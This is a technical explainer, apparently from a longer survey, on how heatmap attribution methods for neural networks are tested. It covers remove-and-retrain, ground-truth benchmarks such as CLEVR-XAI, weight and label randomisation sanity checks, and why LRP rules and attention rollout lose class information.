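LRP's heatmaps were also the easiest to compress. On SUN397, they averaged 14 KB as JPEG files, compared with 20 KB for deconvolution and 25 KB for saliency maps. Samek and colleagues treat low complexity as a secondary sign of quality, but a blank image would compress even better while explaining nothing.

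### Retraining after removal

The main objection to removal tests is that the score may fall only because a photograph full of noisy patches is unlike anything in the training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the images, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

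Their proposed remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmaps were at identifying informative pixels. The test takes a lot of computation, since trying 18 kinds of heatmap at five levels on three datasets, with five training runs each, means training 1,350 networks.

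Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random choice of pixels, on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, an edge detector that doesn't use the network. The same three methods had appeared to work when the network wasn't retrained. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants tend to remove whole objects, but don't know why the variants work so well.

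Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative, so strongly negative derivatives came last. A saliency map uses absolute values, which rank pixels in the same order as squared derivatives. Squared gradients without averaging did slightly better than random, and this is a fairer estimate for saliency maps than the result for signed gradients. The study left out LRP and deconvolution, so it doesn't overturn the 2015 ranking.

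### What retraining can't show

Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining with an experiment on artificial data that had 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, the model lost accuracy quickly, as if the informative features had been removed first. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they began to remove the informative features.

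However, the network whose accuracy is measured is no longer the one that produced the heatmap. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are exact copies and the original network uses only x₁. A faithful heatmap ranks x₁ first. After x₁ is removed, the new network learns to use x₂ and is just as accurate, so the faithful heatmap appears to have identified nothing important. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy is removed, which reveals the redundancy. But that drop doesn't show which copy the original network relied on, because it reflects only what the data contain.

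The shape of the gaps left by removal can also reveal the correct label. If a heatmap traces the outline of a bird, blanking those pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap that a new network can learn to recognise. Random removal leaves no such shape. This might be one reason some heatmaps did worse than random removal, although the experiment doesn't establish that.

### Removing from both ends

Another way to allow for the damage keeps the original network and takes less computation. It uses the removal score from the BERT study of leave-one-out effects, which is the average output when the least relevant features are removed first minus the average output when the most relevant are removed first. In the numerical example above, the score is 8.5 − 6.5 = 2. Both runs remove the same number of features, so some of the effect of unfamiliar inputs cancels. Some remains because the two runs produce different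 damaged inputs along the way.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same kind of score on models that predict a cell's type from gene activity. Cell2Sentence is a language model that takes a cell as a list of gene names, sorted by how active each gene is, and scGPT takes the names together with the activity values.

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
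| LRP, attention weights fixed | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Both versions of LRP beat every other method on all three models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same measure to choose the LRP rules for each model, which gives LRP some advantage. The choice between the two versions can't explain LRP's lead, because even the worse version beat the other methods, though its margin over Integrated Gradients on the Pythia model was small.

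The other methods varied a great deal. Integrated Gradients nearly matched LRP on one model and did much worse than a random order on another, so a good result on one transformer is weak evidence that a method will work on another. Gradient × input was worse than random on both language models. Rollout was no better than random on them but did somewhat better on scGPT. Its bias towards early tokens could explain this, because the two language models have a causal mask and scGPT doesn't. The comparison didn't include plain gradients, so it provides no score for saliency maps.

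### An input that matters but carries no signal

Removal tests need a model but no right answer. When researchers do supply a right answer, they have to decide what it means for an input to matter. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, illustrate the difficulty with a linear model of two inputs:

- x₁ = signal + noise
- x₂ = noise

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. The second input, x₂, contains no signal, yet its weight has the same magnitude as that of x₁. If the noise reached x₂ at half strength, the correct model would be x₁ − 2x₂, and x₂ would have the larger weight. The weights depend mainly on the noise the model must cancel.

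With a signal of 0.5 and noise of 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. The methods give these heatmaps:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 | 1 |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | 1 | −1 |
| Basic LRP | 2.5 | −2 |
| Signal alone, multiplied by the weights | 0.5 | 0 |

Kindermans and colleagues consider the last row correct. LRP's result is that row plus (2, −2), the contribution of the noise. These two numbers cancel in the output, but they remain visible in the heatmap because they belong to different inputs. The researchers attribute the noisy look of heatmaps from the basic rule to such leftover contributions.

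In terms of deep Taylor decomposition, the basic rule compares the input with (0, 0). Comparing it with the noise alone, (2, 2), would give the desired (0.5, 0). PatternAttribution, the researchers' own method, learns this comparison point from data by measuring how each input varies with the output. Here x₁ varies with the output and x₂ doesn't, so x₂ receives nothing. In VGG-16, the researchers found that these learned directions captured more of the information in each unit's input than the weight directions did.

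Zero is the right answer for x₂ if the question is whether x₂ contains evidence about the signal. But the model does use x₂, since setting it to zero changes the output from 0.5 to 2.5. Retraining without x₂ would also show that it matters. If signal and noise vary equally, a linear model that sees only x₁ can explain just half of the variation in the signal, while the original explains all of it. LRP's −2 accurately describes what the model does with x₂. It misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that x₂ contains evidence about the signal, a mistake that a doctor looking for signs of disease in a scan could easily make.

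### Questions about rendered objects

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built a test that leaves the image and the network unchanged. It pairs 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten geometric objects on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns a single object, and the researchers assume that a faithful heatmap should highlight that object. Their network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly.

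Mass accuracy scores a heatmap by the share of its total relevance that falls on the object. Rank accuracy selects the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the object contains, and counts the fraction that lie on the object. Suppose four pixels have relevances of 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the object covers the first and third. The mass accuracy is 7/10. The two highest-ranked pixels are the first and second, and only the first lies on the object, so the rank accuracy is ½.

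The table shows the average mass accuracy for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | All | Large objects only |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Deconvolution and Grad-CAM did by far the worst. Deconvolution had come second in 2015, so its rank depends heavily on the test or the network. The network is the more likely cause here, because deconvolution relies on max-pooling and the network's description mentions none. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations have disagreed about which method is most faithful, even on the same benchmarks. Removal tests can also disagree with weight randomisation tests.

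Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the benchmark's answers, so the scores show what a method can achieve rather than what a typical user would get. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black image. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with its recommended settings. LRP did best with the z-plus rule in all hidden layers and a special rule for the pixels. Composites, which had worked better in the ImageNet study by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, were no better here and sometimes worse. Using the ε rule in every layer gave very poor results.

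The mass scores mostly use squared relevance, which emphasises the largest values. If the object has a relevance of 3 and the background 1, squaring raises the object's share from 75% to 90%. Squaring also removes the signs, so the benchmark can't show whether negative relevance marks evidence against an answer.

Like the 2015 comparison, this one involved an inventor of LRP and ranked LRP first. The researchers checked their main assumption by restricting the test to questions about colour, whose answers are visible only on the object itself. This raised the scores of the three best methods by at most 0.02, so the network probably didn't often take the answer from elsewhere in the image. It could still have used other areas in the way the linear example used x₂, for instance by using the grey surface to correct for the lighting. A heatmap that showed this accurately would lose points.

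A high score also doesn't prove that a method can explain why the network preferred one answer to another. Guided backpropagation scored higher than the plain gradient overall, although it barely responds to the choice of class in ImageNet networks. The CLEVR-XAI network combines the question with the image features, so a new question changes which units are active, and guided backpropagation can trace those units back to the right object. Testing sensitivity to the class would require keeping the question fixed and explaining a different answer, such as "rubber" instead of "metal".

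### A gene network with known links

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also simulated cells with 128 genes and specified which genes regulate which. They trained a model to predict how the activity of all genes changes after an intervention on one, and used LRP to look for the links the model had learned.

LRP assigned relevance to the part of the input that identifies the altered gene. This relevance recovered the true links about as well as the model's predictions did. Relevance assigned to the gene's normal activity recovered some direct links, but did not show whether those links raised or lowered the activity of other genes.

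It is hard to tell whether the heatmaps or the model caused these limits. Across all genes, the model made larger errors than a baseline that always predicts the average response, and even a faithful heatmap can't show links the model never learned. The researchers therefore also removed information about the altered gene from the input and recorded how the predictions changed. These changes agreed well with LRP, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.814. The removal test measures faithfulness more directly because it compares the heatmap with the model rather than with the simulated biology.

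The experiment also shows that the choice of control can change the conclusion. In a more realistic version, the researchers assumed that an analyst knew only which of the six most strongly affected genes were direct targets. LRP's selections matched these targets more often than they matched randomly chosen ones. But LRP did not do significantly better on the true network than on rewired networks in which each gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. It had mostly picked out strongly affected genes, without distinguishing direct targets from genes affected indirectly through other genes.

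### Planted spurious cues

People often use heatmaps to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Researchers can test whether heatmaps reveal this by planting a misleading cue in the training data, so that they know the network depends on it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images whose backgrounds predicted the class. The heatmaps showed that the network relied on the background. But when the researchers asked people to judge whether various networks were fit for use, the participants failed to identify the defective ones from the heatmaps and relied mainly on the predicted labels.

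In the first of these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations for cases where the user didn't know the cue in advance. The explanations were ineffective at detecting it, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap can highlight the background but can't show that the blur matters. Heatmaps also sometimes made a network appear to rely on a cue when it didn't.

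The copyright tag was an easier case because it was visible, confined to one corner and meaningful to anyone who saw it. Given the 2022 results, it is essential to check any such suspicion by editing the images, because a false alarm otherwise looks the same as a real discovery.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some methods can do no better than random guessing at certain tasks, such as predicting whether a small increase in a feature will raise or lower the model's output. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, provided the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline.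 A method is linear, as Wang and colleagues define it, if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which the features could be added. On the three-unit network, with a baseline of zeros, adding x₁ first raises the score by 6 and adding it second lowers the score by 1, so SHAP gives x₁ 2.5. Adding x₂ first raises the score by 2 and adding it second lowers the score by 5, so x₂ receives −1.5.

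Two functions of a single input can have the same attribution but respond differently to a small change in that input. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, any complete method must give the input x = 1 an attribution of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f, which has a slope of 1 there, and lowers g, which has a slope of −1. The attributions are the same because they depend only on the functions' values at 0 and 1.

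The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, though Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. It doesn't apply to saliency maps, deconvolution, guided backpropagation or attention rollout, because none of them is complete. Basic LRP equals gradient × input, which is complete only in special cases such as ReLU networks without biases. In those networks, dividing each share by its input recovers the gradient. For the three-unit network, dividing (6, −5) by (2, 1) gives (3, −5), which correctly predicts the effect of a small change.

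Integrated Gradients and SHAP may still be right about the quantity they divide up, but the theorem shows that their attributions may not answer other questions people use them for. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. For example, to learn whether a slight increase in x raises the output, it is enough to increase x slightly and rerun the model.

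## Randomising weights and labels

Unlike removal tests, which alter the input to see how the network responds, randomisation tests alter the network to see how the heatmap for the same input changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a heatmap that stays the same when those weights are randomised can't explain what the network learned.

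One test replaces a network's weights with random values to check whether a method's map depends on them. The gradient of a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. An edge detector doesn't use the network's weights, so its output for a given photograph stays the same. A second test retrains the network on random labels.

### Destroying the weights

In cascading randomisation, the researcher

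1. computes a heatmap from the trained network,
2. replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and computes the heatmap again,
3. does the same to the next layer down, while the layers above it stay random, and
4. continues until every layer is random.

Step 2 alone makes the network's predictions useless, although the layers below still detect the same features. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which shows how much the heatmap depends on each layer.

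Adebayo and colleagues compared the new heatmaps with the originals using four measures:

- the rank correlation of the absolute values,
- the rank correlation of the signed values,
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and is near 1 when they match, and
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a picture.

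To check that high values would be meaningful, they also compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested Inception v3 on ImageNet, randomising the network's weights in 17 stages. It also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format.

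Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because they changed as the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel. Adebayo and colleagues reported that neither method's maps changed, however much of the network they randomised.

That last claim was too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code had kept both kinds of map identical when the early layers changed. With the bug fixed, the guided backpropagation map does change with those layers, as Nie and colleagues had found when they randomised only the first layer of VGG-16. But the map stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG-16's last layer. Since that layer decides between the classes, the method fails the test even without the bug.

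The bug also casts doubt on an example from 2018. Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and to a copy with entirely random weights. The two heatmaps were almost indistinguishable, but the copy's early layers were random, and the bug had its effect in those layers.

### Why gradient × input still looks right

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute rank correlation and SSIM stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

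Both methods multiply by the input, and the input doesn't change. Suppose six pixels have the values 0, 0, 2, 2, 9 and 9. Two unrelated gradients then give:

| | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 2, −2, 9, −9 |
| Random network | 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, −2, −2, 9, 9 |

The signed rank correlation between the two products is 0, but their absolute values are identical, so anyone who looks only at pixel brightness will think that the two networks use the same evidence. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar test on real images, multiplying each image by two random vectors in place of gradients. The structure of the image dominated both products, especially in images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are zero.

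The network therefore influences these heatmaps largely through their signs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* discarded signs when drawing saliency maps, which does little harm when the map is a plain gradient. Discarding them from gradient × input removes much of what distinguishes a trained network from a random one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which disputes what such tests can establish, cites a finding that Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison includes the signs.

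### Training on shuffled labels

The second test randomises the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of those images. A large network can do this by memorising the images individually. The trained network did no better than guessing on new images. They then computed heatmaps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the correct labels.

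The test matters to anyone who uses heatmaps to learn about the data. If a heatmap of a CT scan looks the same after the model is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation map also changed, but it still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer might well accept it as an explanation. In the gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps, many values changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clear. These results come only from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the black backgrounds make the effect of multiplying by the input especially strong.

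### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, so it would fail both tests completely. When Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heatmaps from Inception v3, some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to it. The most similar came from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the methods that had failed the tests.

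The edges of an object often coincide with what a person expects the network to use. A viewer who sees a bird's beak and wings outlined may assume the network relied on them, without noticing that every other edge in the picture is outlined too. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

A gradient map can show edges even if the network has not learned to detect them. Suppose a random filter, (3, −2), is applied along the row of pixels 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, followed by a ReLU at each position, and the results are summed. Before the ReLU, the responses are 1, 1, −7, 5 and 5, so only the unit that straddles the edge is inactive. Within the uniform areas, apart from the ends of the row, each pixel belongs to two active units and has a derivative of 3 − 2 = 1, whether the area is dark or bright. The two pixels next to the edge each belong to only one active unit, so their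 derivatives are −2 and 3. The gradient map therefore marks the edge, although the filter is untrained.

Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network with one random filter of 3 by 3 pixels, and found that several kinds of heatmap acted like edge detectors on it. They suggest, but don't prove, that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers. So edges in a heatmap may come from the convolutional architecture. In a deep network, this effect evidently isn't strong enough to keep a plain gradient map the same when the weights change.

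### Extending the test to LRP

The 2018 study concentrated on gradients and their variants. Sixt and colleagues asked whether other methods that modify the backward pass would fail as well. They tested several versions of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs. They also tested a six-layer network on CIFAR-10.

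The random-logit test leaves the network unchanged. The researcher explains the score of the correct class, then that of a randomly chosen class, and compares the two heatmaps. The SSIM between them was very close to 1 for one group of methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For one photograph, the z-plus rule on VGG-16 produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

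The weight randomisation test divided the methods into the same two groups. In the failing group, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the cascade had reached the convolutional layers. Random weights in the last layer can make the explained score negative, and the z-plus rule then makes every relevance value negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and recorded the higher similarity.

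Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a black or blurred image, and propagates the differences. The basic LRP rule also passed, but Sixt and colleagues classify it as a gradient method because it equals gradient × input in these networks.

### How the class disappears on the way down

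For a given image, the z-plus rule divides each unit's relevance among the units below it in non-negative proportions that are the same for every class. The class enters only through the relevance at the top, where the backward pass starts.

Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. Passing through a layer then means multiplying by the matrix

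[[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

If class A starts with all its relevance in the first unit and class B with all of it in the second, the shares develop as follows:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) |

The two classes start with opposite vectors but end with almost the same heatmap, because each layer shrinks the difference between them to a fifth of its size. Both rows still add up to 1, so no relevance has been lost. A method can therefore satisfy conservation and still give every class the same map. Randomising the top layer changes only the starting vector, which is why the same methods failed both tests.

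Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃, … approaches a limit, their product converges to a matrix of rank 1:

A₁A₂A₃ ⋯ = cγᵀ

Multiplying a rank-1 matrix cγᵀ by any vector v gives a multiple of c, because γᵀv is a number. The starting vector can then change only the size and sign of the heatmap, and programs usually rescale heatmaps for display. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix can only produce vectors inside that cone, and the cone keeps narrowing with further multiplications until a single direction remains.

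The theorem excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are perpendicular. For example, the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] never mixes the two units, so the classes stay distinct. The theorem also describes infinitely many layers, while VGG-16 has 16. To see how fast the convergence is, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the sizes of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the directions of the columns were numerically indistinguishable.

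### Measuring the convergence

Real networks have convolutions, which mix only nearby positions, so Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence directly. Their measure, cosine similarity convergence, replaces the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors and propagates both towards the input. At each layer, it records the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. In the example above, the cosine starts at 0, rises to 0.92 after one layer and reaches 0.9999998 after five.

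On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, almost every method except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached at least 0.99. The z-plus rule was among the fastest, and PatternAttribution was slower. Even in the six-layer network, the median for z-plus was within a millionth of 1. These measurements are stronger evidence than the similarity of two finished heatmaps because they show where in the network information about the class disappears.

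*Playing the Network Backward* provides a complementary measurement by representing the backward pass as a distribution of walks through the network and comparing these distributions before and after cascading randomisation. The distributions differed clearly even when the heatmaps remained similar. A heatmap can therefore stay nearly the same when the calculation behind it has changed.

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution fail for a different reason. They tend to recover the image, which makes them insensitive to the class. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they set negative signals to zero, so their backward pass isn't a matrix product.

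### Which LRP rules escape

Negative shares can prevent the convergence, but they don't always. If only one of the 0.4s in the example is negative, as in [[0.6, −0.4], [0.4, 0.6]], the vectors for the two classes remain perpendicular however many layers they pass through. If both 0.4s are negative, class A ends at (0.50016, −0.49984) and class B at (−0.49984, 0.50016). The signs are opposite, but maps that show only absolute values would look the same.

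The choice of rule has the following effects:

- The basic rule doesn't converge, but its maps have the noise of gradient × input.
- The z-plus rule converges fastest, and deep Taylor decomposition shares the problem because its rules were designed to give non-negative shares.
- The αβ rule with the popular setting α = 2, β = 1 includes negative shares and still converges.
- With α = 5, β = 4, the αβ rule converges less on VGG-16, at the price of noisier maps, but still does so considerably on ResNet-50.

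The last two results suggest that the amount of negative relevance matters more than whether any is present. DeepLIFT also treats positive and negative contributions separately, but it lets them influence each other as they propagate back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

Composites partly fix this problem because they apply the αβ rule only in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the relevance that reaches the convolutions still depends on the class. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights, the brightness of each region in the heatmap changed, but the details within each region seemed to stay the same. This is consistent with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' finding that composites highlighted different animals in a photograph of a cat and a dog. A composite can show which animal mattered,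 but fine details such as whiskers or the edge of an ear are weak evidence of what the network used to recognise it.

Composites helped less on ResNet-50. This network has one fully connected layer, whose input is an average over all positions of a 7 by 7 grid. In the backward pass, every position receives the same vector, so the class does not yet affect which region is bright. The convolutions that follow each cover 3 by 3 positions, and after a few of them, information from almost the whole grid has mixed.

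Another repair is to subtract the heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen one. In the two-unit example, A minus B is (0.00032, −0.00032), which gives the right input the higher score. But each further layer would shrink this difference by a factor of five. Sixt and colleagues conclude that subtraction makes the map more sensitive to the class but does not remove the convergence.

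They also suggest why so few people had noticed the failure. Photographs in the standard collections usually show one object, so a map that is the same for every class still highlights the right object. When a map looks wrong, it is easy to blame the network instead of the method. The failure may also be harmless in some applications. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, which affects the whole brain and can be predicted from local features alone.

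### Attention maps and the classifier head

For attention maps, part of the test's outcome follows from the architecture and needs no experiment. A transformer layer's attention matrix depends only on the input and the weights of that layer and the layers before it. Attention rollout averages each of these matrices with the identity and multiplies the results together. Neither calculation uses the weights of the classifier head, which turns the final vector into class scores. Randomising the head therefore makes the network's predictions random but leaves raw attention and rollout exactly unchanged, with an SSIM and a rank correlation of 1.

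Attention weights in the last layer don't depend on the head, or on that layer's value matrices or feed-forward layer, so randomising any of these leaves them unchanged. A map of the first layer's attention would stay the same until the cascade reached that layer, by which time the rest of the network would already be random.

*DecompX* (2023) makes the same point about a more elaborate family of methods, which track the vectors each token contributes and measure their lengths. Since these methods stop before the classification head, changes to the head have no effect on their scores. *DecompX* continues the decomposition through the head, so each class gets its own set of scores, which add up to the model's score for that class.

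Rollout has a further weakness. It multiplies non-negative matrices, so the theorem of Sixt and colleagues applies to their product too. If every layer has the matrix [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]], the product of 12 layers has the rows (0.671, 0.329) and (0.657, 0.343), so both positions draw on the two tokens in almost the same proportions. A thirteenth layer could only mix these rows, which would keep the first token's share between 0.657 and 0.671 whatever its attention weights. In a deep transformer, rollout may therefore change little even when the cascade randomises the upper layers' queries and keys. The size of the change depends on how widely the lower layers spread their attention.

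### Published tests on transformers

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, tested a heatmap that does include the classifier head. They modified the vision transformer so that its classification token is a plain sum of contributions from the image patches. Applying the head to each contribution separately gives each patch's share of the class score. When they randomised the head, the correlation with the original map immediately fell below 0.5, then stayed roughly level as they randomised further layers. Their larger modified model was less accurate than DeiT-B, an ordinary vision transformer, classifying 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly compared with 81.1%.

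Some other tests skip the step that attention maps must fail, which is randomising the head alone. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomising the attention modules of DeiT-Small from the top block down destroyed its maps. This shows that the maps depend on the attention modules, but raw attention maps would also change in such a test, so randomising only the head would have been more informative. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) ran a cascading randomisation test of Grad-ECLIP on ViT-B/16 and judged by eye that the maps changed.

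*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports results for several methods on a vision transformer for medical images, and they show how much the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the similarity measure. The map that the model itself produces appears to fail by cosine similarity, which was still 0.963 with the original map after full randomisation, but to pass by two other measures. The rank correlation between patches had become negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10.

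These numbers are compatible because two smooth, non-negative maps can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the patches differently. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −0.5. A gradient-based version of rollout also kept a cosine near 1 in this test, as did RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the model's output. RISE maps are computed from that output, so their high cosine can hardly mean that they do not depend on the model. Integrated Gradients changed most, with a cosine of 0.628.

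### Published tests on object detectors

An object detector finds each object in a photograph, names its class and draws a box around it, so a heatmap can explain either the class score or a coordinate of the box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They examined 15 photographs and scored how the heatmaps changed using a checklist that covered edges, texture and artefacts, among other things. Higher scores mean that the map was more sensitive to the weights:

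| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad did not change the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, and call EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three. The guided backpropagation result has a simpler explanation, because guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only at ReLUs and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on this detector.

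On Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps. SSIM stayed comparatively high because the patterns resembled each other, even though the grid had shifted. The 2018 comparison with random noise could not have revealed this problem, since noise has no repeating pattern.

Padmanabhan and colleagues say in one place that every method passed, because all the maps had changed to some degree, and in another that Faster R-CNN failed. Neither their checklist nor SSIM has a threshold for how much a map must change to pass.

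For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris with random class labels and distorted boxes until it reached a mean average precision of 80% on the training images. None of the explanation methods failed the test. For some objects, however, the maps differed only in texture and in the strength of their values, so the researchers suggest running the test separately for each class.

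## What a pass or a fail in a randomisation test shows

Randomisation tests and removal tests can rank the same heatmap methods in nearly opposite orders. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in randomisation tests, which randomise the network's weights, but clearly better in removal tests, which cover parts of the image. Five of the six researchers had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in explaining its poor results in randomisation tests, but anyone can check the formulas behind most of their argument.

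The experiments used three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The removal test replaced the 30 regions that a heatmap ranked highest, one by one, with the same regions from a blurred copy, and recorded the predicted probability each time. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered photograph looks more natural than one full of random patches. The randomisation test was the cascading version and used SSIM to measure similarity.

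### How noise earns a good score

For each patch of two heatmaps A and B, SSIM is

(2μAμB + C₁)/(μA² + μB² + C₁) × (2σAB + C₂)/(σA² + σB² + C₂)

where μA and μB are the means, σA² and σB² are the variances, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The covariance σAB is positive if the two maps tend to be bright in the same places. Suppose the means match, so that the first factor is 1, both variances are 0.05, and C₂ is 0.0009, a common choice for maps scaled from 0 to 1. Identical maps have a covariance of 0.05 and an SSIM of 1. With half that covariance the SSIM is 0.50, and with no covariance it is 0.009.

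In the randomisation test, a low SSIM is a good result. Binder and colleagues prove that if the means and variances of two maps are fixed and their covariance isn't negative, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A program that ignored the network and generated a new map of random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

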